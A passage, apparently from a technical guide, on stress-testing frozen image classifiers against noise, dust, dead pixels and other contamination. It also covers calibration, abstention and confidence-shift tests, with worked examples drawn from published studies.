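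High frequencies also carry useful information. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving detail almost invisible to people, and a network trained on the results still classified more than half of the test photographs correctly. A network that learns to use such detail gains accuracy on clean images but becomes easier to disrupt with noise.

To trace errors to a particular layer, a tester can record layer outputs as well as the errors themselves. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) did this for the first convolution. If a noise pattern strongly changes that layer's output and also causes errors, the early filters are a likely cause.

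A disturbance's effect on accuracy depends on more than its frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as artificial fog, expecting this to improve its accuracy on fog. At the highest fog severity, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. A sensitivity map therefore cannot replace a test with realistic noise.

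### Re-estimating the normalisation averages

If outdated normalisation averages cause some of the errors, updating them should recover some accuracy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C. They ran altered images through a trained network, recalculated μ and s for every filter, and left all the learned weights alone. The images needed no labels. With few images, they blended the old and new values:

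new average = (N × training average + n × test average) / (N + n)

where n is the number of altered images and N sets how much to trust the training average. They blended the variances in the same way.

With all 50,000 images of each alteration and severity, ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and its mCE, for which lower is better, fell from 76.7 to 62.2. Eight images raised accuracy to 48.6%, and one image lowered the mCE to 71.4. All 25 standard networks that Schneider and colleagues tried improved. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) separately raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 48.7% and found that a few images, such as 32, were enough for large gains.

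This recovery shows that the filters still held useful information, but the later layers could not use it because it was on the wrong scale. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of unaltered photographs correctly. The alterations lowered its accuracy by about 37 points, and the new averages restored 11.5 of those points, or nearly a third. These figures are averaged over 15 alterations, so the share restored for noise alone could differ.

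The earlier numerical example shows why the recovery is only partial. Suppose the average responses to two classes differ by 3 units, which is one standard deviation on clean images. If noise doubles the standard deviation, the same difference is only half a standard deviation. New averages restore the overall scale, but the classes still overlap more than they did on clean images.

A tester can use this as a diagnosis by running the classifier once with its stored averages and once with re-estimated ones. Only the first result belongs on the frozen classifier's accuracy curve. The tester should also re-estimate the averages on clean images first, to check that the procedure doesn't lower accuracy. The images used for re-estimation need a normal mix of classes, because a batch containing only dogs would shift the averages even without noise.

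Some networks gained nothing from new averages. A very large network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs had an mCE of 45.7 with its original averages and 47.3 with new ones. Outdated averages are probably not the main cause of such a network's remaining errors.

A network can also avoid outdated averages by calculating them from each image. ResNet-50 networks built this way had an mCE of 72.4, compared with 76.7 for the standard version and 62.2 for the standard version with re-estimated averages (lower is better). Most vision transformers also normalise each image using its own values, so they have no stored averages to re-estimate and this diagnosis does not work for them.

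### Transformers and large pretrained models

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 families. These models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate classifier can use. For each image and type of perturbation, the researchers measured how far the embeddings spread apart across five severity levels. Within the CLIP family, transformers had a smaller spread than convolutional networks of similar size for all nine perturbations, including noise. The comparison does not show which feature of the transformers was responsible.

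They also measured the accuracy of two transformer-based classifiers, averaged over noise levels from 2% to 10% of the brightness range:

| Test images | Classifier | Clean | With Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (50,000) | CLIP | 68.4% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet (50,000) | DINOv2 | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Food101 (25,250) | CLIP | 92.0% | 86.6% |
| Food101 (25,250) | DINOv2 | 94.1% | 89.7% |

The same noise lowered accuracy more on Food101, a collection of food photographs, than on ImageNet. Tolerance therefore depends on the classes as well as the model, perhaps because telling similar dishes apart takes finer detail. The noise was fairly mild, and averaging over five levels hides any sharp drop at the strongest levels. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) used noise of 30% and 50% of the brightness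 range and retrained the transformer to handle it.

In medical imaging, transformers are not always robust. In *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) tested five frozen models on brain scans with seven kinds of artificial defect, including Rician noise at 7% to 15% of the brightness range. The most stable model overall was a transformer trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, but another transformer was highly sensitive to several defects. A third, trained on 5.24 million brain images, had only intermediate stability.

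Mielcarz and colleagues also found that a model's internal representation can change without collapsing. In many conditions, the scans' embeddings stayed about as varied as before, but their similarities to one another changed substantially. A tester who checks only whether all the embeddings have become alike could miss this. The study did not measure classification accuracy, so it does not show how many wrong diagnoses such changes would cause.

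### People, networks and unfamiliar noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three convolutional networks on 12 kinds of image alteration. The 82,880 human answers came from laboratory experiments, usually with five or six people each. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern meant to stop further visual processing, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle.

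As noise increased, the networks' accuracy fell much faster than people's. People continued to use all 16 categories about equally, while the networks assigned more and more images to just a few. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle". People were more accurate on the same images, so the images still contained enough information to do better.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on altered images. A network trained on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, classified images with that noise more accurately than people did. To most people, uniform noise looks similar to salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, but a network trained on either kind did no better than guessing on the other.

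Adding more variety to the training images did not solve the problem. Networks trained on eight kinds of alteration handled all eight well, but scored only 11% to 14% on the one kind of noise left out of training. Random guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Testing with only one noise model can be seriously misleading. If a classifier trained with Gaussian noise passes a Gaussian noise test, the result may show only that it has learned to handle that noise. Training on one distortion can improve tolerance of another, as with the optical classifier that tolerated misalignment better after training on phase distortions, but a tester cannot assume that it will.

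The tester should use both a noise model fitted to the detector and a different kind of noise model, such as one that makes large changes to a few pixels instead of small changes to all of them. Rodner and colleagues found that setting 4% of pixel values to zero reduced performance on bird photographs by 20% for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and 10% for VGG19, although people could hardly see the difference. The tester should record a separate training range for each kind of noise.

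### Two MRI classifiers that exchanged rank

*Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (Roberts, John and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that classify brain scans by sex. One is a convolutional network pretrained on the UK Biobank, a much larger collection. The other is a small transformer that describes each scan using 64 fixed patterns, each covering the whole volume. Neither model was trained with added noise.

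The study used 566 scans in five rounds, testing on a different fifth each time, and added Rician noise only to the test scans. The table gives the average AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random scan from one class above a random scan from the other (0.5 for guessing).

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Convolutional network | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.991 | 0.931 |
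| 9 | 0.991 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.930 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 0.883 |
| 1/4 | 0.308 | 0.795 |
| 1/9 | 0.454 | 0.747 |

The small transformer benefits from the same averaging as the 20-by-20 patch, on a much larger scale. Each of its 64 numbers combines 884,736 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). A plain average over that many would make independent noise about 940 times weaker. At a ratio of 1/4, the correlation between noisy and clean voxels was 0.04, but the combined values still helped to separate the classes.

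The experiment does not isolate the cause, because the models also differed in size and training data. The convolutional network's results at a ratio of 1 varied widely between the five rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The experiment included no ratios between 4 and 1, so the ratios at which the ranking reversed and the convolutional network failed are unknown. A hospital whose scans always have a ratio above 4 should still prefer the convolutional network.

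Some changes in ranking happen because the models were not trained on noisy images. When *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* retrained its reconstruction programs on noisy scans, the correlation between their rankings on clean and noisy scans rose from about 0.04 to 0.61. A buyer who cannot retrain the models should compare them at the noise levels expected in use.

### Noise missing from simulated training images

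Scientists often train classifiers on simulations because they have too few labelled experimental images. *Ion counting and temperature determination of Coulomb-crystallized laser-cooled ions in traps* (Yin and Willitsch, 2025) does this for images of ions (charged atoms) that lasers have cooled into an ordered crystal. One network estimates the temperature and another the number of ions. In the main tests, which used 2,200 simulated images for temperature and 7,200 for ion number, the networks were right 92% and 93% of the time, respectively, on simulated images held back from training.

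For an experimental image, similar networks with coarser categories gave a temperature of 5 millikelvin and an ion count of 200. Unlike the simulated images, the experimental image contained noise. Yin and Willitsch added Gaussian noise to the simulations and retrained both networks, which then gave 9 millikelvin and 190 ions for the same image. Accuracy on simulated images fell to 86% for temperature and 87% for ion number.

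The first predicted temperature was the lowest the network could output. Colder ions move less and form sharper spots, so the grain may have lowered the prediction by resembling sharp detail. The new predictions looked more realistic when Yin and Willitsch compared the experimental image with simulations by eye. But they showed results for only three experimental images, had no independent measurements of temperature or ion number, and chose the noise strength after trying six values. The example shows that leaving out noise can change a prediction considerably, but it doesn't show how accurate the new predictions are.

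## Dust, lines and other contamination in one part of the image

A speck of dust on a camera sensor may darken 1% of the picture and leave the rest unchanged. Scratches, dead pixels, pen marks and stray bright lines also affect only part of an image, and many of them appear in the same place in every picture the camera takes. Such contamination can ruin a classifier's accuracy or have no effect, depending on where it falls and what it looks like.

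### Three ways a small mark causes errors

A mark can hide evidence the classifier needs, as when mud covers the first digit of a speed-limit sign and no classifier could tell 30 from 80. To test whether hidden evidence explains a drop in accuracy, the tester covers the same area with a plain patch that matches the surrounding colour. If accuracy falls about as much as it did with the mud, the missing content is enough to explain the drop.

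A mark can also add false evidence for some class. Some space telescopes spread the light of each star into a streak with a compact spot beside it. *Slitless Spectroscopy Source Detection Using YOLO Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes a program that searches for these streaks and spots. Cosmic rays, fast particles that strike the detector, leave marks that resemble the spots and made the program slightly worse at finding the real ones. The tester can check for false evidence by placing the mark where it covers nothing important and counting how often the classifier wrongly predicts each class. If most of the errors are predictions of one class, the mark probably resembles something the classifier associates with that class.

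The third effect comes from preprocessing, which can spread a local defect to the whole image. Suppose the software divides each image by its brightest pixel, which normally has a value of 200. If a faulty pixel reads 2,000, every other pixel becomes ten times fainter than usual. If the software then stores the image in 256 grey levels, the real content occupies only the lowest 26. The tester can repeat the test with the scale factor from the clean image. If accuracy recovers, the scaling caused the loss. This repeat is only for diagnosis, so the accuracy curve should still use the classifier's normal preprocessing.

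Simple arithmetic can sometimes rule out two of the three explanations. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) changed between one and five pixels per image. White pixels lowered accuracy by roughly 45% on MNIST digits but only about 6% on CIFAR photographs. Black pixels hardly mattered on MNIST, where most of the background is already black. Five pixels can hide at most 0.6% of a digit image, and the digits already contain white or nearly white pixels, so dividing by the brightest pixel would change little. False evidence is the most likely explanation, perhaps because the network had rarely seen bright pixels in those places.

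### What to vary

The main settings are the marks' area, intensity, shape, number and position. The tester should change one at a time, because a single large patch can hide a whole object, while many small ones with the same total area leave some of each part visible.

The number of marks is a poor measure of severity on its own. A thousand black pixels cover 2% of a 224-by-224 photograph but would more than fill an MNIST digit. Marks can also overlap. If n marks each cover a fraction a of the image and land at random, the expected share covered is

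1 − (1 − a)^n

*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) adds 30 to 100 dust grains to each simulated picture from a spacecraft. If each grain covered 1% of the image, 30 grains would cover 26% and 100 would cover 63%.

For dust and dirt, intensity is the share of light blocked. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) uses four grades for dirty car cameras: clear, transparent (colours may change but outlines survive), semi-transparent (shapes are visibly distorted) and opaque. A clear drop of water can count as opaque if it bends the light so much that nothing behind it is recognisable. For hot pixels, which read too high, intensity is the added brightness. *MaxiMask and MaxiTrack* (2019), which describes tools for finding defects in astronomical images, simulates isolated hot and dead pixels at 0.02% to 0.05% of the image, which would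 be 10 to 25 pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

The size of the affected area is also not enough to determine when the label stops being valid. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a pathologist judged 100 small crops of tissue images, many with folds, blur, pen marks or other defects. A rule that allowed at most 1% defective area rejected 22 of the 43 crops the pathologist considered usable. In 21 of those 22, defects covered between 5% and 10% of the area. This was one person's judgement of a sample chosen to include many defects, but it suggests that experts can often use an image despite a small defect.

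### Equal energy does not mean equal difficulty

To compare a small mark with noise across the whole image, a tester might give them the same energy, which is the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Noise with standard deviation σ on N pixels has an average energy of Nσ². If the same energy falls on only a fraction f of the pixels, the amplitude there has to be

σ / √f

Noise with standard deviation σ across the whole image has the same energy as noise with standard deviation 10σ in a patch covering 1% of the pixels. For example, noise of 5 brightness units everywhere has the same energy as noise of 50 units in such a patch.

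The effect on a simple classifier shows why these two changes are not equally difficult. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w, noise across the whole image typically shifts it by σ‖w‖. Noise confined to the patch shifts it by

σ‖w‖ × √(s / f)

where s is the patch's share of the total squared weight. Averaged over all positions, the squared shift is the same as for whole-image noise. At any one position it can be very different. A 1% patch that holds 20% of the squared weight has 4.5 times the effect of the whole-image noise, and a patch on pixels with no weight has no effect.

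Real contaminants are also more likely than noise to change neighboring pixels in the same direction. A patch covering 1% of a 224-by-224 image contains about 500 pixels. If each pixel randomly rises or falls by about 10σ, the patch's average brightness changes by only about 0.45σ. If they all brighten by 10σ, as they might under a smear of reflected light, the average rises by the full 10σ. Both changes have the same energy, but a network could easily mistake the bright patch for an object.

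The comparison fails for very small marks, because a pixel can't be brighter than white, which limits how much energy a small mark can have. It also works badly for opaque dirt, because the energy depends on what the dirt covers. A black speck has no energy on a black background but a great deal on a white shirt. Covered area and opacity are better scales for dirt.

### Mapping accuracy by position

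To make a position map, the tester places one contaminant in the top left corner of every test image and measures accuracy, then moves the contaminant one step and repeats until it has covered the whole image. The steps should be no longer than the contaminant is wide, so that no part of the image is skipped. With a 10-by-10 grid of positions and 1,000 images, this takes 100,000 classifications.

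A grain of dust on a sensor stays where it lands, so each camera gets the accuracy for one position, not the mean over all of them. Suppose accuracy is 94% at 84 of the positions and 65% at the 16 in the centre. The mean is 89%, which passes a threshold of 85%, but one camera in six would get 65% for as long as its grain stayed near the centre. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), which tests programs that help robots map their surroundings, reproduces fixed dirt by keeping it in the same place in every frame of a video.

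The mean is useful for a manufacturer with thousands of cameras, or for contamination that moves between pictures, such as cosmic-ray hits. The worst position shows what could happen to the owner of a single camera, so a report needs both. As with any worst-case figure, the tester should measure the worst position again with new images. Choosing the worst position separately for each image is a harder test than choosing one for the whole set, and resembles the strict rotation scores of Engstrom and colleagues.

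*AdvRain* (2023) comes closer to that strict standard. It uses optimisation to design patterns of water drops on a lens that cause as many errors as possible. Ten drops lowered a network's accuracy on ImageNet by about 30%, and 20 drops lowered it by more than 40%. Ordinary rain would probably do less harm, because its drops land at random.

### Marks on the object and marks beside it

A position map can be hard to read when objects appear in different places. If the tester has an outline of each object, they can get a clearer comparison by placing the same mark once on the object and once on the background. A mark on the object may hide evidence, add false evidence or both. Since a mark on the background hides only the surroundings, a large drop in performance there suggests false evidence, an effect of preprocessing or a classifier that relies on the surroundings.

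Parreño Centeno and colleagues found signs of such reliance in models that classify microscope slides of lymph nodes as cancerous or normal. The models work on small patches cut from each slide. In 27 of 244 slides, the software that selects tissue had also included patches from outside the tissue that contained marks made by the scanner. They removed every patch that seemed to be more than half background and ran the unchanged models again. The classification of 4 of the 27 slides changed in at least one of three trained models.

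In one cancerous slide, these background patches made up 19.5% of the input but received 94.9% of the model's attention, the weighting that decides how much each patch counts. Without them, the model's predicted probability of cancer fell from 96% to 15%. The original prediction was correct but depended heavily on mostly empty patches. Because the test removed all such patches, it can't show whether the scanner mark itself was responsible.

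Watermarks allow a cleaner test, since the tester can add the same one to any photograph. ImageNet-W is a version of ImageNet with a watermark on every image. Many of the carton photographs in the original training set have a similar watermark, so a network can learn to treat the writing as evidence of a carton. The photographs with and without the mark show the same object, so a shift towards "carton" must come from the watermark. *SwordBench* uses such pairs with frozen image models. It estimates the direction v in which the watermark moves a model's internal representation h, then removes that component:

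h′ = h − (v · h) v

where v has length 1. If the classifier's performance returns to its level on the unmarked photographs, that direction was carrying the watermark's influence.

Replacing the whole background tests for the same weakness on a larger scale. With photographs, the tester has to cut out the object, and the cut edge can affect the classification. Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* by using three-dimensional models of a dog and a vehicle. Their software can swap, blur or fade the background without changing the object. The tester can also show the classifier the background alone. If it still outputs "dog", it has learned to associate that label with the places where people photograph dogs.

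Medical images contain similar clues. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to remove signs of disease from chest X-rays while leaving everything else in place. Unlike most stress tests, this changes the correct label, from diseased to healthy. A COVID-19 classifier still labelled edited images as diseased because it relied on differences between hospitals, such as the markers that staff place beside the patient. Another classifier, meant to detect collapsed lungs, instead detected the drains that doctors insert to treat them.

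Collapsed lungs and drains usually appear together in an ordinary generator's training images, so the generator tends to remove both, which might have spoiled this test. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore used one mask for the area to change and another for the area to keep.

### Ways to make contaminants

Blank squares are the easiest to make, and their area is known exactly. They are good for measuring how much the classifier depends on each part of the image. But few real contaminants have straight edges and a uniform colour, and the edges themselves may affect a network's output.

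Drawn shapes can look more natural. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* draws dirt as dark spots with soft edges. Where two spots overlap, it keeps the more opaque one instead of adding them, which would produce unrealistically black areas. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a collection of altered driving images, uses pictures of real scratches and blends them with the photograph:

new pixel = (1 − α) × original + α × scratch

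where α is the opacity of the scratch at that point.

A physical simulation calculates the shadow that a dust grain casts on the sensor. Light reaches each pixel in a cone about t/N wide at height t above the sensor, where N is the lens's f-number. For a grain 0.1 mm wide on a cover glass 1 mm above the sensor, the cone is 0.5 mm wide at f/2, so the grain blocks at most 4% of the light to any pixel. At f/16 the cone is only 0.06 mm wide, and the grain leaves a black spot. Drawing one fixed spot on every image would miss how the shadow changes with the f-number.

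The simulation also has to apply the mark at the right stage. Dust blocks light before it reaches the sensor, so darkening the finished image to simulate dust leaves too little shot noise, as does darkening it to simulate a dimmer scene. Cosmic rays instead add electrons to those already in the pixel.

In *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024) simulated sensor dust to help a camera factory decide which units to scrap. The factory had few real examples to test with because clean rooms prevent most blemishes. The researchers varied the size and darkness of the simulated blemishes and measured how well a model could still detect objects in road scenes.

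Real artefacts cut from other images have the right texture and shape. *Cosmic Ray Detection and Rejection for CSST* (2025) cuts isolated cosmic-ray hits from simulated telescope images and adds them to small images of stars and galaxies at various positions. The same method works with hits from a real detector. The tester has to soften the cut edges and remove the old background, or the pasted piece will add its own noise and brightness.

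Contaminating the object before photographing it avoids these problems. For *ICONIC-444*, a collection of 3.1 million pictures from an industrial sorting machine, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) drilled holes in pasta, broke it and painted coloured dots on it, so the light and camera noise are real. But they photographed each item only once, so there is no clean picture of the same piece for comparison.

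### Pasting real defects into tissue images

Parreño Centeno and colleagues also tested pasted artefacts on models that segment breast cancer images into tumour and stroma, the supporting tissue around it. They cut out real folds, pen marks, dust and other defects, then pasted them into 288 test images until the defects covered about 5%, 15% or 30% of the area. The defects came from slides that they had not used to make training images, and every model received the same altered images.

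They compared four ways of training the model, with three training runs each. The score is the Dice overlap averaged over tumour and stroma, and a perfect score is 1.

| Added to the training images | Score with 30% of the area covered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.836 |
| Clean tissue from other images | 0.844 |
| Plain patches shaped like real defects | 0.852 |
| Real defects | 0.896 |

The model trained without additions scored 0.914 on the original images, and the pasted defects lowered its score by 0.078. Training with real defects recovered about three quarters of that loss and left the score on the original images unchanged. Training with plain patches of the same shapes recovered only about a fifth. A model that handles plain patches well may therefore still fail on real dirt, so a test that uses only plain patches could overstate the model's tolerance.

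The benefit of training with real defects may be smaller in practice, because the same pasting method produced both the training and test images, and the model could have learned to recognise pasted edges. All 288 images also contained some defects before the test, and the study did not compare the results with slides that had naturally acquired the same amount of damage.

### Dirt on camera lenses

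In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) tested three networks on traffic signs from Germany, Belgium and Italy. They imitated 13 kinds of camera failure with 103 settings in total, including 36 pictures of dirt and 15 of broken lenses laid over each sign. Networks trained on these altered images were far more accurate on them than networks with ordinary training. They also made fewer mistakes on clean signs, with errors in the largest test set falling from 82 in 12,570 images to none.

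However, Atif and colleagues used the same 36 dirt pictures in both training and testing. The signs were different, but a network could have learned to ignore those particular splashes. Holding some dirt pictures back from training, as the tissue study did with its defects, would show whether the tolerance extends to new patterns.

Another approach is to reject dirty images before classifying them. *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation* (Kaur, Karmakar and Imran, 2026) tested this on traffic signs under several conditions, including dirty lenses. They report an average accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 77.5% for the best method that tried to clean up the images. The two figures are hard to compare because the higher one covers only the images that passed the filter. A car can't skip a road sign when its lens is dirty, so such a system also needs to report how many images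 it rejects.

Real pairs of dirty and clean photographs would be the best check on all these simulations. *SIDL* (Choi, Park and Kim, 2025) pairs smartphone pictures taken through water drops, fingerprints and dust with clean pictures of the same scenes. It was made for image restoration, but a tester could run a frozen classifier on both versions and count how often the predicted class changes.

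### Dead pixels in a gamma-ray telescope

Cherenkov telescopes record faint flashes of light that gamma rays and other particles produce in the atmosphere. Most come from protons and other charged particles, and a classifier has to pick out the few from gamma rays. Some camera pixels are usually dead or switched off, often because a bright star is in view.

Parsons, Mitchell and Ohm (2022), in *Investigations of the Systematic Uncertainties in Convolutional Neural Network Based Analysis*, simulated nine telescopes and trained a network on images without dead pixels. When they then set a random 5% of the pixels to zero, or about 80 of the 1,600 in each camera, the network accepted around 20% fewer gamma rays. Filling each dead pixel with the average of its four neighbours reduced the loss to a few per cent.

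Filling the black gaps only repeats what the neighbouring pixels already show, so most of the loss can't have come from evidence hidden by the gaps. More likely, the gaps made the smooth flashes of gamma rays look ragged, as proton flashes often do. When the gaps are filled, the tolerance limit applies to the network and the filling step together.

Parsons and colleagues used a simplified simulation and warn that their effect sizes are only a rough guide. They also expect that newer telescopes will very rarely have more than a few per cent of dead pixels. Random dead pixels are also a mild case. A failed electronics module can remove a whole block, and pixels in the middle of the block have no working neighbours to average.

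## How the failures look and which can be caught with the weights fixed

Two classifiers can lose the same accuracy to the same noise and still fail in different ways. One might spread its errors over all classes with low confidence, so that a person could check the doubtful images, while the other might assign almost every image to one class, such as "healthy", with near certainty. A tester who records the predictions and confidences during a stress test can tell these failures apart and find out which warning signals would have worked without labels.

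### Six patterns in the recorded predictions

- In a gradual decline, accuracy falls a little at each step, as it did when Maheshwari rotated ImageNet photographs. Individual images may still fail abruptly. If the tester notes the severity at which each image first goes wrong, a gradual curve means that these severities are widely spread.
- In a sudden drop, most images fail within a narrow range of severities. The tester should add severities inside that range, because large steps can make a gradual decline look sudden.
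- In a collapse, one class receives most of the predictions, like "bottle" in the noise tests of Geirhos and colleagues. Counting how often the classifier predicts each class reveals this even without labels.
- In an exchange, the classifier confuses two similar classes, such as 6 and 9, while its accuracy on the others hardly changes.
- Harm to a subgroup appears only if the tester splits the results by something other than class, such as the scanner or the patient's age. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans come from an older scanner, and blur lowers accuracy on those from 90% to 60% without affecting the rest. Overall accuracy falls by only 3 points. With 100 images the margin of error is almost 10 points, so small subgroups need extra images.
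- With confident errors, mean confidence stays high while accuracy falls. Plotting both against severity makes the gap visible.

A confusion matrix, which counts the images for each combination of true and predicted class, helps with collapses and exchanges. Suppose a classifier gives these results on 1,000 noisy chest X-rays:

| True class | Predicted healthy | Predicted pneumonia | Predicted tuberculosis | Correct |
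|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (700) | 665 | 35 | 0 | 95% |
| Pneumonia (250) | 25 | 225 | 0 | 90% |
| Tuberculosis (50) | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

Overall accuracy is 89%, which passes a threshold of 85%, but the classifier never predicts tuberculosis. Balanced accuracy, the average of the three class accuracies, is only 62%. The tester should compare this matrix with the one at zero severity, because the classifier may miss tuberculosis even without noise.

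The errors in this matrix are also mostly in one direction. The classifier labels 80% of tuberculosis images as pneumonia but no pneumonia images as tuberculosis. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) looked for such imbalances in the answers that Geirhos and colleagues had collected from people and networks. For each pair of classes A and B, they compared the share of A images labeled B with the share of B images labeled A.

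People had unbalanced errors for more of the pairs than networks did (71% versus 54%), but their average difference was smaller (0.042 versus 0.141). The size of the difference is the more reliable result because the number of unbalanced pairs also depends on how many answers each person gave. Each observer averaged between 0.024 and 0.043, while the ordinary networks averaged at least 0.121.

The networks' excess errors fell on about five of the 16 classes on average, and the class that received the most changed with the perturbation. A tester who finds that noise pushes images towards "bottle" therefore can't assume that blur will do the same. Caglar and colleagues also found concentrated errors in 15 newer models. Some networks trained on distorted images had weaker imbalances than people did, but their imbalances still involved fewer pairs of classes.

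### Confidence calibration

Confidence calibration is agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the images that it labels with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the images into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

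where n_b is the number of images in bin b, N is the total, and confidence_b is the mean confidence in that bin. Suppose 1,000 altered images fall into three bins:

| Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 98% | 80% | 18 |
| 200 | 85% | 50% | 35 |
| 100 | 64% | 40% | 24 |

Mean confidence is 92% and accuracy is 70%. The ECE is 0.7 × 18 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.1 × 24 = 22 points. Someone who trusted the confidences would expect 80 errors in 1,000 images and get 300.

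The ECE here equals the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) because the classifier is overconfident in every bin. If it were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the signed gap could be zero while the ECE was large. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. One that guesses at random among ten equally common classes, with 10% confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated.

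The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a number T before softmax turns them into confidences. With T = 2, scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give confidences of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19 instead of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted class stays the same. Developers choose T using labelled images, which are normally clean, and the best value for clean images may be wrong for altered ones. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling often fails even under moderate shift.

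In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in models for satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on the outputs of each of 16 frozen networks, then froze the classifiers too. They tested these models on four image collections with artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five severities. Average accuracy on clean images was 84%.

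| Perturbation | Accuracy at severity 3 | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

Almost every model became overconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with severity. On clean images the ECE was about 4 points. At cloud severity 3 it averaged 40 points for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 24 points for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two groups also differed in size and design, so the training images may not explain the difference. At severity 5 the cloud covered the whole image and may have hidden the class in many pictures. Low accuracy would be expected on those pictures, but a well-calibrated model would also have had low confidence.

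Calibration on clean images was almost uncorrelated with calibration under cloud (rank correlation 0.07 at severity 3). Lehmann and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, using 400 clean images from each collection to choose the temperature T. At cloud severity 3, it changed the ECE of the satellite-trained group from 40.0 to 40.3 points. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but raised the ECE on clean images from about 4 points to 11.

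### Abstaining when confidence is low

A system can abstain, or decline to answer, when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of images for which it still gives an answer. In the three-bin example, answering only for images in the top bin gives 70% coverage and raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. A person would have to check the other 300 images.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such results with a perfect ordering, in which every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is

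1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

With a and c both at 70%, a perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy, so the example falls 20 points short.

Better calibration does little to close this gap. If rescaling the confidence scores doesn't change how the images are ranked, the same images are rejected at a given coverage. Temperature scaling can change the ranking slightly when there are more than two classes. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it improved calibration but left the gap nearly unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap more, but this isn't possible with only a single frozen classifier.

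Abstention works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Rabanser and Papernot found that this ordering got worse as they increased the damage to small photographs. It was also worse on cancer images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. For the satellite models, rejecting the least confident 10% of images helped under mild conditions, but the benefit shrank towards zero as the cloud thickened. A tester can check whether abstention still helps by fixing the confidence threshold in advance and plotting coverage and the accuracy of the accepted answers at every severity.

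### Testing whether the confidences have changed

One low confidence is weak evidence of a problem, because familiar images sometimes produce low confidence too. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, tested five networks on photographs of ten kinds of animal that were not among their classes. A confidence threshold separated these from familiar images only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.64. Their alternative looks at a whole batch:

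1. When the classifier is installed and working normally, record its confidences on typical images. This step needs no labels.
2. During use, collect the confidences for a new batch of m images.
3. For every confidence value, compare the share of the batch below that value with the share of the reference images below it. Let D be the largest difference.
4. Raise an alarm if D is greater than √(−ln(α/2) / 2m), where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms.

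With 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is 5.1 percentage points. If 20% of the reference confidences were below 0.8, the alarm would sound when 26% of the new ones were. With 100 images, the limit is 16 points. A factory that ran the test every hour at the 1% rate would get a false alarm about every four days. A rate of 0.01% would reduce that to one about every 14 months, but would raise the limit for 1,000 images to 7.0 points.

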